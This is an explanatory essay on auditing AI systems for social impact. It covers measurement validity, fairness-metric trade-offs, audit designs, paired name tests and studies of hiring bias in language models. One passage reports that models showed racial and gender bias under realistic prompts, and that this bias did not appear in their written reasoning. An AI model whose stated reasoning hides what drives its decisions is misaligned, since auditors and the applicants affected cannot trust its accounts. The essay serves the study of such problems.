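# Auditing AI systems for social impact: how to make audits repeatable, valid and independent

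## What is an AI audit, and what would make one scientific?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. Regulators, academics, journalists, campaign groups, law firms and consultancies carry out audits. They have tested software that ranks job applicants, estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, recognises faces or picks the posts in a social media feed. The practice spread during the 2010s, and governments have since begun to require it. For example, a 2021 New York City law requires employers who screen candidates with automated tools to publish an audit of those tools.

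An audit for social impact examines how a system affects people. It measures, for example, who gets an interview, a loan or hospital treatment, and tests whether the software is the reason. Anyone can produce a number and call it an audit, but it is harder to establish when other people should believe that number.

### The parts of an audit

Suppose an employer uses a tool that scores CVs and forwards the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter. An audit needs a defined system to examine, in this case a specific version of the tool as this employer uses it. It needs a criterion, which is a rule, threshold or claim to judge the tool by, for example that women should advance at no less than four-fifths of the men's rate. It needs evidence, such as a year of applications with the tool's scores, and a finding on whether the tool met the criterion. Finally, someone must be able to act on the finding,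 whether that is the employer, a regulator or a court.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as having a named target, stated expectations, a purpose of accountability, and assessors separate from the engineers who built the system. A team inside the same company can qualify if it is separate enough. It is easy to forget that an audit also needs someone who can act on it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a relation to a forum, such as a regulator or a review board, that can demand information, argue about it and impose a sanction. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) stresses that an audit supplies only the information. The forum still has to argue about it and impose any sanction.

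Benchmarks, impact assessments and certifications are often mistaken for audits. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and a score becomes audit evidence only when someone compares it with a criterion for a particular system. Birhane and colleagues accordingly excluded studies of fairness in the abstract and of hypothetical models that researchers had trained themselves. An impact assessment made before a system is used is a forecast, usually by the developer or buyer, of harms that might follow. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, distinguish assessments from audits by their results. An assessment can end in an open-ended list of risks, while the kind of audit they propose must reach a determination, such as pass or fail. A certification is a formal statement that a system meets a standard. It may be based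 on an audit, but many audits don't lead to a certificate.

It also matters who does the checking, but the terms for auditors vary. Everyone agrees that an organisation auditing itself is doing an internal audit, but sources differ on what to call a firm it hires. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls the firm's work a second-party audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the firm an external auditor. Birhane and colleagues call it an internal auditor because of the contract, and they count the "independent auditors" of the EU's Digital Services Act as internal too. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the New York law, count a paid auditor as external so long as strong safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. From here on, a third-party audit is one by a body outside both the audited organisation and its contractors,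 and a hired firm is a contracted auditor. How far a fee compromises a contracted auditor is discussed later.

### Testers and accountants

The word "audit" came to AI from two sources, one of which was the social-science audit study. *AI Auditing*, a set of 2026 lecture slides by Head and Metaxa, traces this kind of study to American activists who visited housing providers in the 1940s to see whether people of colour got equal treatment. After Britain and the United States outlawed housing discrimination in the 1960s, researchers sent out teams of testers who resembled one another in everything but ethnicity or origin. The testers applied for the same flats and jobs, and the researchers recorded who succeeded. Later researchers sent written applications instead of testers. In the best-known case, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and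 Chicago with CVs that differed in the name at the top. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than black-sounding ones.

The other ancestor of the AI audit is the financial audit. A firm's managers draw up its accounts, and an auditor checks them against accounting standards and gives an opinion that investors and lenders can rely on. The firm has to give the auditor its records. Industries such as aerospace have similar regimes for safety. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) identifies three conditions that those regimes share: independent outside auditors, a traceable process tied to a standard, and evidence gathered at the same level as the requirement. Under the last condition, a requirement on the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft. Similarly, in hiring, a test of the scoring model alone cannot establish who gets interviews,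 because recruiters also influence that decision.

People were testing software from outside well before the practice had a name. SABRE, the reservation system American Airlines built in 1960, kept leaving rival carriers' flights out of its search results. The rivals compiled data on the pattern, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias" (Danaé Metaxa, *Opening AI's Black Box*, Penn Engineering, 2026). Christian Sandvig and colleagues formally proposed "algorithm auditing" in 2014, and *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale and colleagues, 2024) credits them with the term.

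### Sweeney's arrest advertisements

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013), published a year before Sandvig's proposal, best shows the tester method at work on software. A Google search for "Latanya Sweeney" had brought up advertisements suggesting that she had been arrested, though the company behind them, a seller of public records called Instant Checkmate, held no arrest record under that name. Sweeney tested whether the appearance of such advertisements varied by race.

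She began with 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on the names that black and white parents give their babies. Because Google matched these advertisements to exact first and last names, she needed the names of real people, and she collected 2,184 full names from the web. She also looked for photographs of these people to check that the first names were a fair guide to race, and they were. Of the pictures she found, 88% of those for black-identifying names showed black people, and 96% of those for white-identifying names showed white people. In September and October 2012 she searched each full name on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's advertisements. She cleared the browser's stored data before each search and recorded what appeared.

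On Reuters, Instant Checkmate's advertisements contained the word "arrest" for 291 of 488 black-identifying names (60%) and 308 of 638 white-identifying names (48%). If race and wording were unrelated, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Sweeney also applied a test from US employment law, under which one group's success rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Counting a neutral advertisement as a success, the rates were 40% for black-identifying names and 52% for white-identifying names. The ratio is 77%, which would fail the test. On google.com, the word appeared in 92% of advertisements for black-identifying names and 80% of those for white-identifying names, though there were only 66 advertisements in the latter group.

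Sweeney could not tell why the word "arrest" appeared more often beside black-identifying names. Advertisers could give Google several wordings for the same search, and Google's software gradually favoured whichever drew the most clicks. Instant Checkmate might have supplied harsher wording for black-identifying names. Or it might have supplied the same wording for every name, and people clicked on "arrest" more often when it appeared beside a black-identifying one. The company told Sweeney that it assigned wording by groups of last names, not first names. That explanation has some merit, because her two groups differed in their surnames as well as their first names, whereas two testers sent to a landlord are meant to differ in only one respect. The disparity existed whatever its cause, but unless the cause is known, nobody can tell whose conduct has to change.

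### An experiment or an inspection

An accountant needs permission and a rulebook to carry out an audit, but Sweeney needed neither. In *Examining the Black Box*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, attributes much of the confusion about algorithm audits to this difference. To computer scientists, an audit is usually a narrow experiment that tests one hypothesis using a system's inputs and outputs. In ordinary speech, it is a broad inspection that certifies whether an organisation complies with the rules.

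Researchers disagree about what access an AI audit involves. Metaxa defines an audit as a way of learning about a system without access to its internals. Lam and colleagues require formal access, and they side with those who doubt that outsiders' tests without it count as audits. Newer papers also differ on what the term covers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for checks of the technology alone and "assurance" for checks that also cover the processes around it, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "audit" for checks of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims.

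The distinction matters because the two kinds of audit fail in different ways. An experiment can reveal a harm that no rule anticipated, but it cannot show that a system is harmless. For example, a hiring tool that treats men and women alike may still mistreat older applicants. An inspection can show that a system meets a particular standard, but AI standards are underdeveloped. Lam and colleagues found no consensus on how to perform an audit. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits that cover the wider system as well as the model, and nearly two-thirds of them proposed or sketched an approach instead of applying an existing one.

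In the kind of audit that Lam and colleagues prefer, the company tests its own system and the auditor only judges the quality of those tests. They make the fair point that people who run tests are badly placed to judge how rigorous the tests are, but they concede that direct testing by the auditor guards better against rubber-stamping. Either way, a claim about effects on people can be no better than the measurement behind it.

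### Validity and repetition

Scientists have terms for the different ways a measurement can fail. Suppose an auditor reports that the CV tool described earlier forwards women's CVs less often than men's.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named for. The auditor has measured a gap in rates and needs to argue separately that the gap amounts to "discrimination". *Internal validity* is the degree to which a study shows that the factor tested caused the difference observed. If women were more likely than men to apply for the most oversubscribed posts, the gap would appear even if the tool ignored gender. A paired test, which submits the same CV under a man's name and then a woman's, rules out that explanation. *External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, places, times and conditions of use. A result from warehouse jobs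 in one city may not hold for nursing posts, or for the same tool after the vendor's next update.

The remaining terms concern repeating an audit. An audit has *repeatability* if the same team gets the same result when it reruns the audit on the same system. Individual searches in Sweeney's study often failed this test. Her list contained 62 full names twice, and on Reuters 37 of those names drew different advertisements, 7 drew the same one and 18 drew none. A single search was therefore unreliable, and only the totals over hundreds of names are informative. *Reproducibility* means that a different team gets the same result using the same method and materials, as when a second auditor finds the same gap using the first one's CVs and instructions. *Replicability* means that a new study with fresh data, here a new set of applicants, reaches the same finding.

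Other sources define "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that it was swapping its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other sciences, so a "replicated" badge from early 2020 means what "reproduced" means now. The US National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" only for work with the original data and code, and "replication" for work on the same question with different data. In this section, reproducibility also covers a second team repeating the measurements with the original method and materials, and replicability always requires new data.

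An audit can pass all these repetition tests and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the CV tool forwards 300 of the men and 270 of the women, giving selection rates of 30% and 27%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For women it is 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.90, comfortably above four-fifths. The same team gets 0.90 on every rerun, a second team gets 0.90 from the same files, and next year's applicants give a similar figure.

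The auditor never collected data on which applicants met the job's requirements. In this example, 400 of the men and 600 of the women did, including everyone the tool forwarded. The tool therefore forwarded 300 of the 400 qualified men (75%) and 270 of the 600 qualified women (45%), a ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. If discrimination means turning away qualified women more often than qualified men, the audit has passed a tool that discriminates, and rerunning it will give the same result. Someone who takes discrimination to mean unequal selection rates overall will say that 0.90 was the right ratio. Repeating the audit cannot settle this disagreement about what discrimination means, so the auditor has to choose a definition before deciding what to count.

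## Does the audit measure the harm it names?

Auditors cannot observe discrimination directly, even after they have defined it. Nor can they directly observe health need, a defendant's risk of reoffending or a chatbot's tendency to stereotype. Social scientists call these ideas constructs, and researchers have to infer them from things they can observe, such as selection rates, medical bills or arrest records. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many harms from unfair software arise because the observed data match the construct poorly and nobody has checked. They recommend measurement modelling, a standard practice in the social sciences in which researchers write down the assumptions that link a construct to the data, then test them.

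### From a concept to a number

Even measuring height involves assumptions. Someone has to decide whether shoes count, and standing height may be the wrong measure for a person who uses a wheelchair. Errors can also differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Anyone who compared the sexes using those profiles would overestimate the height gap, however many profiles they collected.

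In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI (systems that produce text or images) poses the kind of measurement problem social scientists have long faced. They divide the work into steps and illustrate them with the example of measuring how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups.

The auditor starts with a loose concept such as "demeaning text", which could cover any group and any kind of insult, and narrows it to a definition precise enough for someone to dispute. For example, the auditor might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and use research in linguistics and psychology to list the patterns that demean them, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. A critic could then point out that the list omits slurs.

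Then the auditor chooses an observable indicator, here the number of times each pattern occurs in an answer, and a way to count it. If people do the counting, it matters whether they are linguists, members of the three groups or online workers with little training. Whoever counts needs written instructions with examples and counterexamples. Finally, the auditor collects a sample of answers, counts the patterns and tests whether the counts measure what they are said to measure.

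Jacobs and Wallach describe several such tests. One is whether the indicator covers the whole concept and nothing else. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. That definition leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Another test is whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Some US school districts rate teachers with a statistical model of their pupils' test scores, and one teacher got a low rating despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. But agreement is reassuring only if the other measure is sound. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree with those of any other tool that relied on arrests.

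A measure should also track only the harm it names. If the count of demeaning text rose and fell exactly with the amount of hostile text of any kind, the auditor would be measuring hostility. The measure should also predict related facts that were not used to produce the count. For example, if demeaning text is a common cause of complaints, answers with high counts should draw more complaints.

Some engineers reply that they already check their measures against labelled data, which are examples that people have marked with the right answer. Wallach and colleagues argue that this is a single, narrow check. Its reliability also depends on the labels, and a label that looks sensible can be badly misleading.

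### Medical costs as a measure of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial software to help pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The study covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, using the software's scores and the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

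The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the coming year, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. It predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 on average for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have passed the software. A paired test that changed a patient's recorded race would also have found no problem, because race was not an input.

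Obermeyer's team then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the score that triggered automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of illness, since people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. But blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function tests also showed that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores.

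Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so software that predicted costs accurately was bound to understate black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' biases.

The team trained three new models on the same data in the same way to find out how much the choice of target mattered. Black patients made up 14.1% of those ranked in the top 3% under the model that predicted costs, 21.0% under the one that predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% under the one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5%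 for the cost model. A hospital that mainly wanted to contain spending might still prefer to predict costs, so the right target depends on what the programme is for.

The paper's headline figure is larger, a rise in black patients' share of automatic selections from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until patients of both races were equally ill at the cut-off. The figure indicates the size of the disparity, and none of the retrained models raised the share by nearly that much.

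The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost target with a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Auditors may be able to catch such errors with far less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records, to identify which of the same three targets was least biased.

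### Why fairness metrics conflict

An auditor with a sound target still has to decide how to compare groups. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves that a tool with the property Northpointe described must make unequal errors if one group reoffends more often than the other. In the COMPAS data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

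In a made-up example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in A and 400 in B will reoffend. A tool scores everyone and flags those above a cut-off. In group B it flags 400 people, 280 of whom reoffend. The table compares this result with the results of three possible cut-offs for group A.

| Group and cut-off | Share flagged | Flagged people who reoffend | Unflagged people who reoffend | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
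|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: flags 400, of whom 280 reoffend | 40% | 70% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| A, low cut-off: flags 600, of whom 420 reoffend | 60% | 70% | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| A, middle cut-off: flags 450, of whom 350 reoffend | 45% | 78% | 27% | 20% | 30% |
| A, high cut-off: flags 400, of whom 320 reoffend | 40% | 80% | 30% | 16% | 36% |

With the low cut-off, the tool is equally calibrated, which means that in both groups a flagged person has a 70% chance of reoffending and an unflagged person a 20% chance. But the tool wrongly flags 36% of the people in group A who would not reoffend, and only 20% of those in group B. The middle cut-off makes the error rates equal, but a flag then means a higher risk in group A than in group B. The high cut-off makes only the selection rates equal.

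A different choice of cut-offs would not solve the problem. Chouldechova derives a formula that ties the quantities together:

wrongly flagged share = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

The share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m), where p is the base rate (the share of the group who reoffend), v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. Suppose v is 70% and m is 30% in both groups, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 40% in group B. The wrongly flagged share is then 1 × 0.43 × 0.7 = 30% in group A and 0.67 × 0.43 × 0.7 = 20% in group B. The difference in base rates accounts for the whole gap. Different base rates also rule out flagging the same share of each group if flagged people are to reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and unflagged people are too.

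Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give a probability instead of a flag. Unless such a tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, it cannot be calibrated in each group while also giving reoffenders the same average score across groups and non-reoffenders the same average score across groups. A tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to human judges who estimate risk.

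If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between the base rates of 51% and 39% reflects policing. That is a good reason to question arrests as an indicator, but it does not resolve the conflict for an auditor who has only arrest data. Even with perfect records of crime, the conflict would remain wherever the true rates differed.

A judge reading a risk score has reason to want it to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly flagged. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over fairness metrics are really disputes about such values, and that framing them as mathematics shuts out the people the system affects. The law does not settle which metric to use either. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*,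 Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) study 15 American legal actions and point to a widespread criticism that researchers' metrics often fail to match legal standards. Even the four-fifths rule is "merely a rule of thumb", according to the US agency that issued it.

Smaller choices, such as which cut-off to use, can also change an audit's verdict. In *Local Law 144* (2023), Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who work for a firm that sells audits, analysed ten hiring models' scores for 77,460 candidates. They found cases where the impact ratio passed the four-fifths test at the median score but failed at the cut-off the company used. Reporting one metric at one cut-off can therefore favour one verdict over another, so readers need to know which metric and cut-off the auditor chose and why.

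### Bias tests for language models

Language models, the software behind chatbots, make all of this harder because they have no single decision to count. Developers and researchers mostly rely on benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine how well 445 benchmarks from leading conferences measure what they claim to. The benchmarks covered abilities such as reasoning, as well as safety and bias. Of these, 78% defined the thing being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested terms, such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its subject, and under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference between two models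 from chance.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the papers date from 2018 to 2024. But even a generous recount would leave many benchmarks without evidence of validity.

Wallach and colleagues make a more specific criticism of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping. Both tests use a broad definition of a stereotype, which was not made more precise before examples were collected from online workers. The workers had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, and they may have disagreed on whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. A model's score therefore reflects an unknown mixture of definitions.

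Other researchers give models the questionnaires that psychologists use on people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and moral views. The tests met some of the usual standards, since most models answered about as consistently as people do and scores on different tests were related in the way theory predicts. The researchers then ranked the models by questionnaire score and by their behaviour in practical tasks. For sexism, racism and the moral trait they examined, the two rankings had either a weak positive correlation or a negative one, so a model that gave more sexist answers, for example, did not reliably behave in a more sexist way.

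This is a serious problem for any audit that infers a chatbot's behavior from a questionnaire. A few tests cannot prove that no questionnaire would work, and the practical tasks could also be flawed measures. But whoever uses a questionnaire has to show that it works, and Wallach and colleagues also warn against using human tests on AI without adapting them. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats women worse when it writes job references would do better to examine references it has written than to give it a questionnaire.

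### Harms that resist counting

Some critics of measurement would say that better indicators don't solve the problem. A benefits claimant may receive the right payment from an automated system and still feel humiliated by how it treated them. A search engine may slowly change what a society takes to be common knowledge, even though no single result is wrong. Jacobs and Wallach accept part of this objection, because metrics that compare groups' outcomes cover only one system and leave out the wider society, including past injustice. They estimate that such metrics could capture at most one or two of the four ideas of equal opportunity that the philosopher Richard Arneson distinguishes. They also warn that people start to treat a measurement as if it were the thing itself, and then easily forget whatever it omits.

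The best reply is that an audit can define and find a harm without counting it. Wallach and colleagues separate the definition of a harm from the instrument that measures it, partly so that people without technical training can debate the definition. In their chatbot example, members of the affected groups might point out that the list of demeaning patterns omits an important one, calling people with disabilities "inspirational". A classifier that looked for insults would probably treat that word as praise. The example also suggests that dignity can be partly measured, since auditors can count such uses of the word once someone has explained why they demean, though they still cannot measure how it feels to read them.

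Affected people can also help decide what to audit. Their reports are one way to carry out the first stage of an audit, which Birhane and colleagues call "harms discovery". The paper gives the example of researchers who studied child-welfare algorithms by holding workshops with affected families and front-line staff. A family can describe what it is like to be under suspicion, which error rates don't measure.

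Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, tested what such workshops can and cannot find. They invited 21 people to try a search engine they had built on Wikipedia articles. It could rank results by matching keywords or with a neural model that responds to meaning, and in one task the researchers had secretly manipulated the ranking. Participants identified possible harms that standard relevance scores do not measure, including effects on what people come to know and how search results represent social groups. They also wanted to see which documents the engine drew on and to have a way to challenge its results.

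The participants trusted the neural model because its results were good, and they did not notice manipulations. Someone would have had to inspect the rankings to find them. The participants were volunteers recruited through a university, and most were under 35, so other users might have named other harms. Workshops of this size can establish that a harm is worth looking for, but not how common it is.

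## Which audit designs can show that the system caused the difference?

An auditor with a sound measure may find a gap between two groups without knowing what caused it. Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements, for example, found a gap but did not establish its cause. To attribute a gap to the system, an auditor has to compare cases that differ in only one respect, which is much easier with some ways of collecting evidence than with others.

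### Ways of collecting evidence

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes five designs for auditing internet platforms: code audits, user surveys, scraping, sock puppets and crowdsourcing. Data donation has since developed from the user survey.

In a *code audit*, researchers read the system's source code. They see the written rules directly, but not the data the rules will process. The typical error is to assume that the code shows how the system behaves. Sandvig and colleagues point out that no platform's code will contain an explicit instruction to discriminate by race, and that harm may arise only when the code processes a particular dataset. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did. Auditors may also get only some of the code, as happened in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026).

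A *user survey* asks people what a platform has shown them. It covers real use, including use that no researcher would think to simulate, but the auditor controls nothing and depends on people's memories and honesty. Surveys can be wrong up to half the time on questions with a socially approved answer, such as whether someone voted.

*Data donation* doesn't rely on users' memory, because they hand over actual records. Sandvig and colleagues had already suggested that browser plug-ins could replace survey answers. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that rideshare drivers use to give their trip and pay records to labour organisers. Donated records can reveal a pay gap that the company has never published. But the auditor still doesn't control who volunteers or how they work, and so can easily mistake a difference between people for a difference in treatment. For example, if the women who donate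 earn less per trip than the men, the reason may be that they drive at different hours.

*Scraping* means sending a website many automated requests and saving the replies. Journalists at *The Atlantic* used it to count 76,897 film categories on Netflix. The auditor controls the requests and their timing but cannot see what the site shows to people with accounts and histories. The usual mistake is to treat replies to a script as typical of what users see.

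With *sock puppets*, the auditor creates automated accounts that are identical except for one attribute and records what each one sees. This allows a true experiment, even on traits that people are reluctant to discuss, such as HIV status. The typical error is to generalise from these accounts to real people, whose behaviour is far more varied. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, notes that simulated users are often too simple. A platform may also detect the accounts and treat them differently.

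In a *crowdsourced audit*, real people carry out set tasks, such as running the same search from different countries. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design, partly because platforms' rules against bots do not apply to people. The auditor controls the task but not each person's account history or device, so they may attribute to the country a difference that came from the accounts.

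*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) dropped the survey from the list and added the "carrier puppet", an account whose actions reach real users, such as one that places an advertisement. A later paper also called *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) widened the purpose of audits from finding discrimination to learning how opaque systems behave in general.

### The paired test

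If a system accepts any input, the auditor may not need a simulated account. Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that responses to an auditor's own queries can be firmly attributed to the system. For example, if two queries differ only in a name and the replies differ consistently, the name caused the difference.

Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned white-sounding and black-sounding names to made-up CVs, so the two sets of applicants were equally qualified on average. CVs with black-sounding names drew callbacks 6.5% of the time. The rate for white-sounding names was about 3.2 percentage points higher, a relative difference of 50%. The researchers could not send an employer the same CV under two names, because the employer would have noticed. An auditor can do this with a language model that starts each request afresh, changing only the name.

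Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, were among the first to do this with real applications. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the CVs and video interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, and asked it to rate each applicant from 1 to 5.

The researchers first calculated impact ratios for the real applicants. When only a score of 5 counted as a pass, black and Hispanic applicants passed at higher rates than white applicants. With a cutoff of 4, white applicants passed at higher rates, and with a cutoff of 3 there was almost no difference. The estimates were imprecise, but even precise ratios could not have shown whether a difference came from a biased model or from real differences in qualifications.

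The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and titles. To check that the changes worked, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and usually more than 90% of the answers matched the intended ones. Across eight models, the women's versions scored moderately higher than the men's, and the black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally scored higher than the white ones. Qualifications could not explain these gaps because they were identical in all eight versions of each application.

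A paired test of names can miss discrimination. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from real applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and a statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text.

### How many cases an audit needs

Pairing also reduces the number of cases an auditor needs. Suppose a tool selects 51% of white applicants and 49% of equally qualified black applicants, and an auditor wants to detect the 2-point gap. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists, and wants an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting the gap if it does exist. The number of comparisons needed is roughly

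n = 7.85 × variance ÷ gap²

The variance measures how much a single comparison varies by chance. The figure 7.85 is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power.

With independent samples, the auditor compares white applicants with different black applicants. A yes-or-no decision with a probability near 50% has a variance of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the two applicants' variances add up to 0.50. To detect a difference of 2 percentage points, the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.50 ÷ 0.02², or about 9,800 people in each group. Much of that variance comes from differences in applicants' strength, and one group may contain more strong applicants by chance.

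In a paired design, the auditor submits each CV under both names. Suppose 94% of CVs get the same decision both times, 4% succeed only under the white-sounding name and 2% only under the black-sounding name. The gap is again 2 points, but the variance falls to about 0.06 because CVs that get the same decision both times add nothing to the difference. The auditor needs 7.85 × 0.06 ÷ 0.02², or about 1,200 pairs.

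In about 72 of those 1,200 pairs, the two names would get different decisions, with 48 favouring the white-sounding name and 24 the black-sounding one. If names made no difference, each of the 72 would be like a coin toss, and a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

Pairing reduces the required sample size more when the tool is consistent. If the tool were so erratic that the two decisions in a pair were unrelated, half the pairs would get different decisions, and the auditor would need about 9,800 pairs. Pairing also helps less when almost everyone succeeds. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants, and 5.8% of pairs got different decisions. At that success rate, independent samples would need about 3,200 people per group to detect a 2-point gap, so pairing cuts the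 number by about two-thirds.

The formula assumes that each pair provides independent evidence, which is untrue if the auditor keeps reusing a few names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) made 5,400 requests per run about an imaginary company founder but used only three names for each combination of gender and origin. More requests would make the result for those names more precise but would not show whether other names get the same treatment. Statistical significance can also depend heavily on how the analysis groups the results. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of document-search software, one association with race was barely significant (p = 0.049) when the analysis grouped results by name pair, but highly significant (p < 0.001) when it grouped them by profession.

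### Hiring tests of newer language models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, using 24,024 pairs of CVs for each. GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model, called back candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with black-sounding names. Of the other 13 models, nine favoured black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps could be due to chance because the researchers tested so many models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well reversed the bias. This is plausible, but the study didn't test the cause, and a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of a trend.

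A model can also show little bias in a simple test but more in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias in leading models when the prompt was short and included an instruction not to discriminate. They then kept that instruction but added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for black and female candidates. The bias was not apparent in the models' written reasoning.

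The newest models did better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). The researchers sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated people one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked people in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 points and very unlikely to exceed 0.5.

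Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their method could have detected a bias by planting artificial ones in the patient rankings. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Their prompts were also minimal, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of bias that Karvonen and Marks found with realistic company details.

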